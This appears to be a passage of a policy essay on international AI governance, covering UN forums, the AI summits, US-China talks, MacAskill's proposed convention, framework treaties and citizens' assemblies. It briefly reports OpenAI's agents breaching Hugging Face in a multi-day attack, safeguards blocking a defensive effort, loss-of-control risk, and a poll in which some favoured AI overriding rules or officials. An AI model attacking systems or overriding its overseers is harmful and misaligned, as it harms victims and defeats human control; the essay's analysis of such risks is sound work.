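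For many smaller countries, the Dialogue is still the only regular meeting on AI governance where they have the same standing as the United States. If a government learns there how much its hospitals have come to depend on a foreign model, it can act at home without waiting for a global agreement.

### The Security Council

The UN Security Council can bind every country. It can impose sanctions or order governments to change their laws, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution.

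The UN Security Council first met formally on AI in July 2023, at Britain's initiative, and the United States convened a second meeting in December 2024 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). The Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of advanced AI on September 23, 2026 (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN Panel, told ambassadors that the companies were choosing to race and could slow down, as they had said they would if they could.

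Altman told the same meeting that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone," according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Amodei proposed starting with a few small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways for governments to verify each other's promises, and finally a global alert system. The session was a briefing at which the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

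The UN Security Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree. On September 28, 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it ordered every country to criminalize the financing of terrorism. Its permanent members don't agree on AI, and a faster procedure wouldn't change that. Slow procedures are a problem for much other UN business, as critics often say, and the Stimson Center has published the argument that many of them date from "an era of telegrams."

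### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. There, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognizing that AI could cause catastrophic harm. They also commissioned a shared scientific assessment, and have kept this commitment better than any other from the summits. The assessment's second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) each nominated an adviser.

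Other promises were kept less well. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Most published a framework, but in 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Governments in Seoul also said they would work toward shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, but they had none when they met in Paris. The leading companies had agreed at Bletchley that governments should test new models before release. Britain's testing body did so for almost three years, until September 2026, when an Anthropic model was released without its testing.

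Meanwhile, the summits' agenda shifted. The host chooses each summit's subject, and no permanent secretariat follows up on earlier promises. France called the Paris meeting of February 2025 an "action" summit and emphasized investment, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. India's "impact" summit in New Delhi in February 2026 focused on access and development. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including the United States and China, as at Bletchley. The New Delhi commitments were voluntary and had little to do with the catastrophic risks discussed at Bletchley.

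Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that at their 2026 summit in France, the Group of Seven rich democracies made their main AI commitments on child safety, though leaders also discussed sharing information about incidents.

### The call for red lines

In September 2025, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. More than 200 prominent people signed it, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement strongly. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without permission.

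No such agreement existed in early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline. The call could not oblige any government to respond when the deadline passed, so it could not work as a trigger. Ressa and Bengio, who also signed the call, now co-chair the UN Panel, where their mandate keeps them from recommending red lines.

An agreement such as a ban on self-copying AI would be valuable, but it would leave open the larger choice of whether one company or thousands of organizations hold the strongest systems.

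### The US-China dialogue

The UN can only discuss AI security choices, most of which the United States and China control. US and Chinese officials held one formal session on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks then lapsed. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new round at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

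The United States and China took four months to hold a dialogue on AI. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York, and their teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported Bessent's proposal that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Putting trade negotiators in charge gets AI onto the agenda of every summit, but it also lets either side trade safety for concessions on tariffs or chips.

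Trump and Xi approved a dialogue and an incident channel at their Washington summit that week. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," using Trump's preferred name for all AI, and said the next exchange would be "by November." The Chinese government called it an AI dialogue and said "in November," according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On the morning of the talks, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

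Berkowitz (2026) immediately pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. Almost two months later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

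Those details would matter within hours. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over the five days of the breach. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether they were facing an accident or an American attack. A quick warning from the US government might have calmed them, but OpenAI would first have had to notice the breach and report it to Washington, and an official would then have had to decide it was serious enough to tell a rival.

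In a crisis, someone also has to answer the call. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore argues that the two governments should make a habit of talking before they need to.

### What came of November

On November 10, Bessent said the next talks would include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, according to Bessent, they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and AI should never launch a major military operation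 by itself.

This goes further than Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is still loose, because an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds counts as "involved," and Bessent mentioned no way to check compliance.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but did not specify them. Bessent may have been describing the same agreement. The leaders are unlikely to have agreed on much more, because at the same summit Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

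Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the Dialogue by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle outstanding tariff issues.

### Whether distrust will block an agreement

Pessimists can point to events in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect these restrictions to test the truce. Bessent also called America's lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. That view gives a government a strong reason not to limit its own developers.

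The suspicion is mutual. Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology," and Chinese officials could easily see an American proposal to slow down as an attempt to keep China in second place.

Optimists don't need to assume that the two sides trust each other. The former US officials in Chow's article argue that Washington would gain from talks by learning about China's progress and weaknesses. This is a good reason to attend, but it may also lead both delegations to reveal very little. Altman told the Security Council that rival countries had cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology.

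Cold War history partly supports his view. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and underwater, which each could detect with its own instruments. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Distrust didn't prevent the treaty, but it limited the ban to tests each side could detect from a distance.

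AI would probably follow the same pattern. Washington would lose little if Beijing failed to use an incident channel, but it could lose its lead if both agreed to limit frontier training and Beijing cheated. A training run is also much harder to detect from abroad than an explosion in the atmosphere. The two governments may therefore agree fairly soon on warnings and on human control of weapons, but not on limits on who may build the strongest systems until verification improves.

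### Breadth or power

| Forum | Who takes part | What it can produce | Power over the frontrunners |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | 40 experts | Findings without recommendations | None |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members and other invited groups | A summary by the co-chairs | None |
| Security Council | 15 countries | Binding resolutions | Only if neither the US nor China uses its veto |
| AI summits | Countries invited by the host | Voluntary promises | None |
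| US-China Dialogue | Two governments | Whatever both accept | Considerable, if both enforce the result at home |

The forums with the most members have no power over the leading companies. The most powerful forum excludes nearly everyone its decisions would affect, and those left out can't assume that Washington and Beijing will look after their interests. The two governments disagree about chips and tariffs, but they might both prefer that nobody else have powerful AI. An agreement to prevent others from getting it could make AI safer in some respects, but it would also establish centralized security without asking the countries that would depend on it.

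The negotiation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests a way to combine the two. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons then won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, before the General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968. The two powers made the treaty possible, and the other countries had some influence over its terms, but not enough to set a deadline for disarmament. The five recognized nuclear powers still have their weapons.

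An AI agreement could take the same route, with the Panel supplying evidence and other governments able to object at the Dialogue. The United States would first have to bring its draft to a UN body, which is unlikely while Trump opposes global control of AI.

In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that Beijing presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. If many of them join, the world could split into two groups of countries, each dependent on a different frontrunner.

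### Few guardians or many as an agenda item

No standing forum appears to have put the choice between centralized and pluralistic security on its agenda. The Security Council may have come closest in its September 2025 debate. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that members disagreed on whether AI governance should be centralized or left to national frameworks. But that disagreement was about who writes the rules, not who runs the security systems. A single world regulator could require every hospital to run its own defenses, and national regulators could each let their hospitals depend on the same American company.

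A year later, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Council about an attack on his company by OpenAI's models. He said his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but those models' safeguards blocked the attempt, so the team used an open model from China. He argued that control of AI by a few companies and countries is a bigger danger than powerful AI itself.

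Delangue's case is the sort of evidence a forum would need to compare, because it covers who could defend themselves, with which systems, and who had the power to stop them. However, his company makes its money from open models, and one attack can't show which kind of security works better. At the same meeting, Amodei and Altman argued for testing, verification and incident reporting, which Roytburg notes are easiest for a few well-funded companies to provide. The ambassadors heard both positions in one session, but had no proposal before them that required them to choose.

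The Global Dialogue could take up the subject most easily. Resolution 79/325 already lists open AI models among the matters for discussion, and the co-chairs of the May 2027 meeting could ask governments which systems their hospitals, banks and power companies should be able to run for themselves. The answers would not bind the companies or the two governments that lead in AI, but they would give those governments a record of what other countries want before the two reach any agreement with each other, unless they do so before May.

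## An international convention called when AI progress accelerates

The UN will hold its next Dialogue in May 2027 regardless of what AI systems can do by then. William MacAskill has proposed a convention whose date would depend on AI's progress instead. Forethought published his research note as work in progress in January 2026 and doesn't plan to continue that line of research.

MacAskill has in mind an intelligence explosion that speeds up technological development about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Governments might then have to deal with many new problems within months or a few years, and losing control of AI would be only one of them.

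### What MacAskill proposes

Governments would first define a threshold that marks the start of the explosion. A panel of leading experts would use technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic statistics as guidance, but would decide for itself whether AI had crossed the threshold. The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month after the panel declared that it had, and would hold an international convention during that month.

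Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't do anything aggressive, such as stealing model weights. MacAskill is mainly thinking of China and some European countries. Kenya, which trains no frontier models, would presumably qualify without changing anything. But the delegates would "provide input," and he expects the United States to keep the final say because he doubts a more equal plan is politically feasible.

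The delegates would draft treaties on matters that have little or no regulation today:

- limits on further AI development, perhaps through limits on energy use, and spending on AI safety;
- proliferation, including whether many actors or only a few should have superintelligence;
- new weapons of mass destruction, and very advanced tools for persuasion or surveillance;
- resources that become valuable, such as solar power in space and fusion fuel in the oceans;
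- the protection of democracy once AI can replace soldiers and police, and of people's economic power once it can replace workers;
- the rights, if any, of digital minds.

MacAskill wants a single convention to cover all these problems because they would arise together and affect each other, and because new problems would need a forum. The proliferation treaty would decide whether security at the highest level of capability is centralized or pluralistic. But his full list has about ten items, so a 30-day convention would have about three days for each.

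### Early enough and late enough

The panel must make its declaration before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and before one country becomes far more powerful than all the others. Until then, other countries can pressure the frontrunner. They could threaten to steal its model weights, refuse to supply equipment, or even retaliate with nuclear weapons. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes machines that leading chip factories depend on, which gives the Netherlands some leverage until American AI can design a substitute.

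The declaration must also come late enough for political leaders to see that an intelligence explosion may be near, and for AI to help the delegates deliberate. This partly answers the Collingridge dilemma, because governments would commit to the meeting early, when doing so seems to demand little of them, and decide the substance later, when they know more. MacAskill adds that a declaration turns a gradual process into a single event, which makes it easier for politicians to act and for campaigners to rally support.

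The period that satisfies both conditions could be very short. Suppose that after leaders become convinced, the length of tasks AI can finish doubles only twice before outside pressure on the frontrunner stops working. At the recent rate METR measured, one doubling every four months, that would take eight months. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, it would take two months, and a panel that took five weeks to agree would leave too little time for a one-month convention. If leaders became convinced only after outside pressure had stopped working, no date would satisfy both conditions.

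### Why the United States might agree

The frontrunner could gain enormous power by continuing, so it isn't obvious why it would stop. MacAskill argues that pausing makes rivals less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack first. He also expects leaders to be uneasy about an intelligence explosion, since they hold power now and can't be sure of keeping it. And he thinks leaders act on ideology as well as national interest, so they might give up a small part of very large gains.

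The argument about theft and attack is the most convincing, but it works only while other countries can still do real damage. The other arguments depend heavily on who is president, and Trump opposes global control of AI. Before Trump's September summit with Xi, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that there was an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. Trump and Xi's November agreement on military AI is similarly narrow, and neither side has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

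MacAskill suggests that AI researchers could force the United States to follow the plan by forming a union whose members would otherwise stop work at the threshold. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" only asked for government support and didn't threaten to stop work.

A short lead would make the United States more reluctant to pause, and a month's pause would give rivals another month to try to steal model weights. MacAskill expects the lead to be longer than a month and thinks rivals would gain more from the negotiations than from theft. If the American lead over China is six to twelve months, as Amodei estimates, a month's pause would shrink it by between a twelfth and a sixth. The lead would barely shrink if China paused too, which it would have to do to send delegates.

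### Whether the treaties would hold

The United States might become so powerful soon after the convention that nobody could make it keep its promises. MacAskill replies that it might keep them anyway, and that the treaties could include guarantees, such as a rule that further AI development must take place in an international project. Such a guarantee would be more reliable than voluntary compliance, but the delegates would have to design the project within the same month. Forethought says in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that it is unclear whether enforcement would work in practice.

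Critics could also point out that the League of Nations and the UN have been fairly weak. MacAskill answers that more specific treaties have done much better, and cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Marrakesh Agreement, which created the World Trade Organization. These treaties have some force, but they give little support to his timetable. Even the Montreal Protocol took nine months from the start of formal negotiations to signature, and the Marrakesh Agreement talks ran from 1986 to 1994. He also assumes that the Western powers are closely allied, which is harder to argue after Washington barred foreigners from two American models and blocked British testing.

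### Passing the buck

MacAskill's convention would help most if the intelligence explosion took between several months and a few years. If it took only days or weeks, it might be nearly over by the time delegates arrived, and if it were very slow, ordinary politics could handle it. He thinks the middle case is the most likely and the fastest is very unlikely. If countries agreed beforehand, the pause could start as soon as AI crossed the threshold.

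He has more sympathy for the objection that planning a convention is "buck-passing" and that governments should regulate now, since even minimal rules might discourage racing and theft. He calls regulating now the most compelling alternative, but thinks later delegates would know more, have better AI to help them deliberate, and have more leaders' support. He also expects planning a convention to lead to more regulation beforehand, since people drafting a country's constitution often do most of the work before the convention meets.

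His other work partly supports the critics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that people can't always leave hard decisions to future AI. Waiting is reasonable for resources in space, because nobody can claim them on a large scale yet, but it is a poor plan for choices that are already becoming hard to reverse, such as which companies guard hospitals.

### False alarms and missed alarms

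A reader's comment on the Forethought note raised a problem that MacAskill doesn't discuss. The explosion might never come, and governments could neglect dangers that built up gradually while everyone waited for it. Or the panel might declare an explosion because AI had met some benchmark, even though progress clearly wasn't exploding. The reader also suspected that some countries would promise large concessions because they expected never to have to deliver them.

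A panel that waits for certainty will probably be too late. If *C* is the harm from a needless convention and *L* the harm from missing a real intelligence explosion, the panel should declare once the probability of an explosion is higher than *C / (C + L)*. If missing an explosion would be nine times as bad as a needless convention, the threshold is 10 percent, and most declarations made near that level would be false alarms. But each false alarm makes governments less willing to attend again, which raises *C* and makes the panel more hesitant to declare.

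Experts meeting today would find mixed evidence. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that an intelligence explosion may be near, but Epoch AI's test of inventive research suggests that it isn't. MacAskill doesn't specify who would appoint the experts, and a government that wanted to avoid a pause could appoint people who would always ask for more data.

One remedy would be to hold the convention by a fixed date even if the panel had declared nothing, but governments would still have to attend. The UN's founders planned a conference for 1955 to review its Charter, and it never took place.

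### Philadelphia, Dumbarton Oaks and San Francisco

| Meeting | Dates | Length | Text prepared beforehand | Main drafters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | May 25 to September 17, 1787 | Almost 4 months | Virginia Plan, with 15 resolutions | James Madison, then committees |
| Dumbarton Oaks | August 21 to October 7, 1944 | 7 weeks | American draft with the basics of the UN Charter | American and British officials |
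| San Francisco | April 25 to June 26, 1945 | 2 months | Dumbarton Oaks proposals | Twelve committees, working from the great powers' text |

The Philadelphia convention, which wrote the US Constitution, was due to open on May 14, 1787, but only eight delegates had arrived. It opened 11 days later, and on May 29 Edmund Randolph presented the Virginia Plan, which Madison had drafted. The delegates debated in secret and shared a language, and many already knew one another. After a month, they had agreed on a legislature with two houses but not on how to divide the seats, according to Teaching American History's day-by-day summary. On June 28 Benjamin Franklin complained of "the small progress we have made after 4 or 5 weeks" and suggested prayers.

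A compromise on the seats passed on July 16, by five states to four with one divided. The convention later adjourned for 11 days while five men wrote a full draft. Ratification took another nine months. The delegates would have produced no constitution if they had gone home after 30 days.

The UN Charter needed even more preparation. American planning began in 1939 and became serious in early 1942, with a subcommittee that met 45 times in nine months. By the end of 1943, the American draft had a small council with a great-power veto, a general assembly, a secretariat and a court, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*. The talks at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, began eight months later. They took place in two rounds because the Soviet and Chinese delegations could not meet together, according to the estate's own history of the talks. The American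 diplomat Charles Bohlen judged that they settled everything except voting in the Security Council and the Soviet demand for 16 seats in the Assembly. Resolving those two issues took a summit at Yalta and further talks with Moscow.

The San Francisco delegates therefore started with most of the text. They still did no substantive work for the first 12 days, until May 7, because they were waiting for the sponsoring powers' joint amendments, according to the U.S. State Department's *Introductory note by the Editor*. The remaining work took 51 days.

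MacAskill writes that the United States wrote almost all of the UN Charter. Van der Merwe and Hadshar partly disagree, citing evidence that American accounts understate Britain's contribution and that Britain let Washington take the credit so that Americans would support the plan. Other great powers had very little influence on the text. Civil society groups at San Francisco got human rights, education and a formal role for themselves into the Charter, but governments ignored them on security and the veto.

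This history supports MacAskill's point that most of the drafting can happen beforehand, but it also suggests that a month is too short even for the last stage and that whoever prepares the draft decides most of what it contains. A country that first saw the treaties when the convention opened could perhaps add a clause on education but would have little chance of changing who holds superintelligence. AI could save some time on paperwork, which was heavy in San Francisco, where the staff copied about half a million sheets a day. The problem in Philadelphia was that large and small states wanted incompatible things, and faster paperwork wouldn't have solved that.

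### A framework first, with details later

A framework convention is a treaty in which countries agree on aims and principles first and add specific obligations later, in separate agreements called protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls for governments to adopt one for AI as soon as possible. The convention would commit them to sharing AI's benefits, reducing global risks and making legitimate decisions about AI's future. A regular conference of the member states would then negotiate the protocols, so urgent ones wouldn't have to wait for agreement on the most controversial ones.

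The paper's first priority is a protocol on safety, with restrictions that depend on the risk:

| Risk to global public safety | Who could develop or run the system |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone, subject to national law |
| Manageable | Licensed developers and users who meet common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | Nobody, until safety methods improve |

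A council of governments would set the risk limits, a scientific commission would assess AI systems, and an agency would monitor compliance. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, few systems would need the joint laboratory. If AI advanced quickly and nobody could control it reliably, even the laboratory would not train the most powerful models. Restrictions would therefore tighten as the assessed risk rose, without anyone having to declare an intelligence explosion. The joint laboratory would centralize security for the most dangerous permitted systems, whereas MacAskill would let his convention decide whether to do so.

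The paper admits that methods for assessing these risks are still at an early stage and that the plan needs arguably unprecedented cooperation. It recommends using the more cautious estimates when scientists disagree. Its best argument for starting early is that governments facing a sudden AI crisis might otherwise improvise a harmful response.

Starting early doesn't guarantee that the protocols come soon. Countries adopted the climate framework convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding emission limits, Kyoto, didn't take effect until 2005. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) recommends a hybrid that covers many issues but includes specific obligations from the start wherever countries already agree. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which Amodei proposed to the Security Council, might be a good candidate.

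The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI took about two years to negotiate before it opened for signature in September 2024, according to a report by GPPi, a think tank in Berlin. The convention lets each country decide how to apply it to private companies, so a stricter treaty would probably take longer. If governments had started on CIGI's version in mid-2024 and worked at the same speed, they would have finished around the time of the Hugging Face breach.

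The two plans could work together. MacAskill says his convention wouldn't replace earlier ones. A framework treaty could appoint the panel, settle who gets a vote and prepare draft protocols. The emergency convention would then start from existing drafts, more like the San Francisco conference than the Philadelphia one.

### From declaration to signature

Suppose governments have done that preparation and the panel declares an explosion on day 0. The dates and delays below are assumptions. The last column shows the total delay so far.

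| Step | Planned day | What could go wrong | Days lost | Actual day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American companies stop frontier training | 1 | The president hesitates or a company sues | 5 | 6 |
| Inspectors confirm other pauses, and delegates arrive | 4 | China limits access to its data centers | 14 | 23 |
| Delegates adopt rules and take up the drafts | 6 | They wait for amendments, as in San Francisco | 12 | 37 |
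| Committees settle the main disputes | 21 | Countries deadlock over who may hold superintelligence | 21 | 73 |
| Governments approve the texts | 27 | Leaders demand changes | 7 | 86 |
| Signature | 30 | Nothing further | 0 | 89 |

A 30-day pause that begins on day 6 ends on day 36, one day before the delegates take up the drafts. Some of these steps could overlap, since committees could start work while inspectors were still checking data centers. But even without the deadlock and every delay after it, the signing would come on day 61, 25 days after the pause ended.

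MacAskill would allow the convention to run longer if it needed more time. It would be safer to extend the pause automatically until the delegates signed or a majority voted to stop. Otherwise, a government that preferred no treaty could talk until day 36. The automatic extension would need a limit, or the same government might never agree to the pause.

Signing also doesn't make a treaty binding. The US Senate approved the UN Charter 32 days after the signing, and the Charter took effect almost three months after that. Countries can agree to apply a treaty provisionally while they ratify it, as they did with the world's main trade agreement from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Without a clause providing for this, American companies could resume training before any of the new limits applied to them.

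The longest delay might come before day 0, while the panel waits for evidence. The public learned about Anthropic's early warning threshold 16 weeks late, and an expert panel that relied on published reports could easily be just as late. Embedded evaluators who reported directly to the panel could remove much of that delay, and governments could require such reporting well before they agreed on a convention.

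## Citizens' assemblies and other public deliberation

Governments would pick the delegates to MacAskill's convention, whereas the members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery. They reflect the population, and they hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions about AI without political accountability. She cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 percent of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63 percent wanted a pause in AI development and data center construction. The organizers of an assembly want to know what people would think after several days with the evidence, whereas a poll like this records their views before they have heard much about the subject.

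### How an assembly works

An assembly starts when a commissioning body, usually a parliament, a ministry or a city council, poses a question. The organizers mail invitations to thousands of random addresses and draw the members from those who accept. They set quotas for age, sex, education and region because people who accept such invitations differ from people who don't. Members hear from experts and interest groups, question them, and discuss the evidence at small tables, where facilitators keep talkative members from dominating. The tables draft recommendations, and the whole assembly amends them and votes. The organizers then deliver a report to the commissioning body, which usually doesn't have to act on it. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* treats the period after the last meeting as one of its three stages.

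In a 2020 review, the OECD found that the average citizens' assembly had about 90 members, who met for 19 days spread over 47 weeks. Citizens' juries were smaller and shorter, averaging 34 people and four days. Costs vary widely. Britain's 2020 climate assembly had 108 members and cost about £520,000, while a French one with 150 members cost more than €5 million.

A small group can easily leave out a minority view or vote differently from the wider population. If 5 percent of a population holds some view, a random group of 40 has a 13 percent chance of including nobody who holds it. For a group of 150, the chance is below 0.1 percent. If 55 percent of the population would back a proposal after hearing the evidence, a random group of 40 would give it a majority about 68 percent of the time, and a group of 150 about 87 percent. Quotas improve these odds somewhat, but discussion can make them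 worse, since people who have talked for days no longer vote independently.

### Forty people in French-speaking Switzerland

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends deliberating about AI. Their final report, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026), describes in unusual detail how they were selected. The federal statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who got a letter, 734 answered a survey, and 177 of those volunteered for all four days. The organizers chose the 40 by a weighted draw, which adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to meet several quotas at once.

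University graduates made up 44 percent of survey respondents and 49 percent of volunteers, but 37.5 percent of the final group. The draw could not correct for every difference between the volunteers and the more than 97 percent of letter recipients who never volunteered. Those people may have had different views on AI or may only have been too busy, and quotas cannot show which.

Nobody had given the members a specific choice to make, so they spent much of the second and third days deciding what to discuss. They narrowed eight clusters of issues to five and wrote 20 proposals. They wanted a federal office for AI, an independent audit body, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. They also wanted more money for sports clubs and theaters, so that people would keep meeting in person.

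The assembly proposed little on security. In the survey, 81 percent of respondents had been very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, and 63 percent about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. On the first concern, the assembly proposed a task force against cybercrime. On the second, it said in its preamble that AI's ability to make its own decisions should be limited. None of its proposals dealt with who should hold the strongest systems. The closest was a request for lasting research funding, including for Apertus, a Swiss open model. A country with its own model depends less on a foreign frontrunner, but the members presented the funding as support for research.

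That proposal also shows how hard it is to keep an organizer's interests out of an assembly. The EPFL AI Center, part of a university that helps develop Apertus, ran and partly funded the assembly, and its co-director gave the main expert talk. The proposal named EPFL as one of the institutions to fund. Members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11 in an exit survey, so they evidently didn't feel pushed. But an assembly that had to choose between a frontrunner and its rivals would need an organizer with nothing to gain from the result.

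No public authority commissioned the assembly or has to respond to it. In the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, the center's co-director, Marcel Salathé, says he hopes to extend the process to the whole country.

Snohomish County, Washington, asked an assembly the narrower question of how the county's own government should use AI, and the county had the power to act on the answer. Over three weekends, 40 residents considered more than 50 recommendations and approved 35, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. A county can decide whether its emergency services depend on one supplier, though not who gets the most capable models.

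### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have consulted many more people than these assemblies did, mostly about how a chatbot should behave. For Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 Americans used the online platform Polis to vote on proposed rules or add their own. Researchers then trained a model on the result, as *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore notes that this model was less biased in some areas than the one trained on Anthropic's own rules.

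Yet a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. The team had input from the model and some outside experts. According to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic has also surveyed 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about what they want from AI. The users didn't deliberate with one another or vote on anything.

OpenAI went further in one respect, by changing its rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80 percent of the time. Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. This is the clearest case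 in this section of public input changing a company's conduct. But OpenAI never checked the final wording with the participants, and it says it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Spec.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses deliberative polling, in which a representative sample answers the same questions before and after hearing experts and talking in small groups. The lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* covers 1,545 people in four countries who discussed how chatbots should treat users. In November 2025 the lab ran a forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India, together with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of agents in medicine and finance but more open to them if a person had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*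 repeats these findings but does not name any product that the company changed as a result.

A few projects deal more directly with security. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, regularly asks people around the world about AI in its Global Dialogues. The nonprofit's *Democracy and AI* reports that the British and American AI safety institutes used the results to help decide what to test. In one round, 28 percent of those asked thought AI should go against existing rules or officials when its own calculations pointed to a better result.

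No company in these projects asked the public who should get access to its strongest model or whether it should publish the model's weights. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that a thorough company constitution can discourage public debate because it makes open questions look settled. Consulting the public about how a chatbot should behave could have the same effect.

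### Whether citizens can judge AI security

In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that assemblies are very good at saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, expertise and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. They are also too slow to direct an emergency response, but they can set limits on it in advance and later review whether officials respected those limits.

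The June order against Fable 5 is a good test of this division. No assembly could have evaluated the Amazon jailbreak report over a weekend. But one that had met in the spring could have recommended that the government give public reasons for any such order, and that the order expire after two weeks unless a court renewed it. Another could have met in the autumn to judge how the Commerce Department had behaved.

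The choice between centralized and pluralistic security is harder to classify because it combines technical estimates with a judgment about values. Let *p* be the chance that someone carries out a catastrophic attack under pluralistic security that a central guardian would have stopped, and *A* the harm from that attack. Let *q* be the chance that a central guardian abuses its power and nobody can remove it, and *B* the harm from that. If everything else is equal, centralized security is better when:

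*p × A > q × B*

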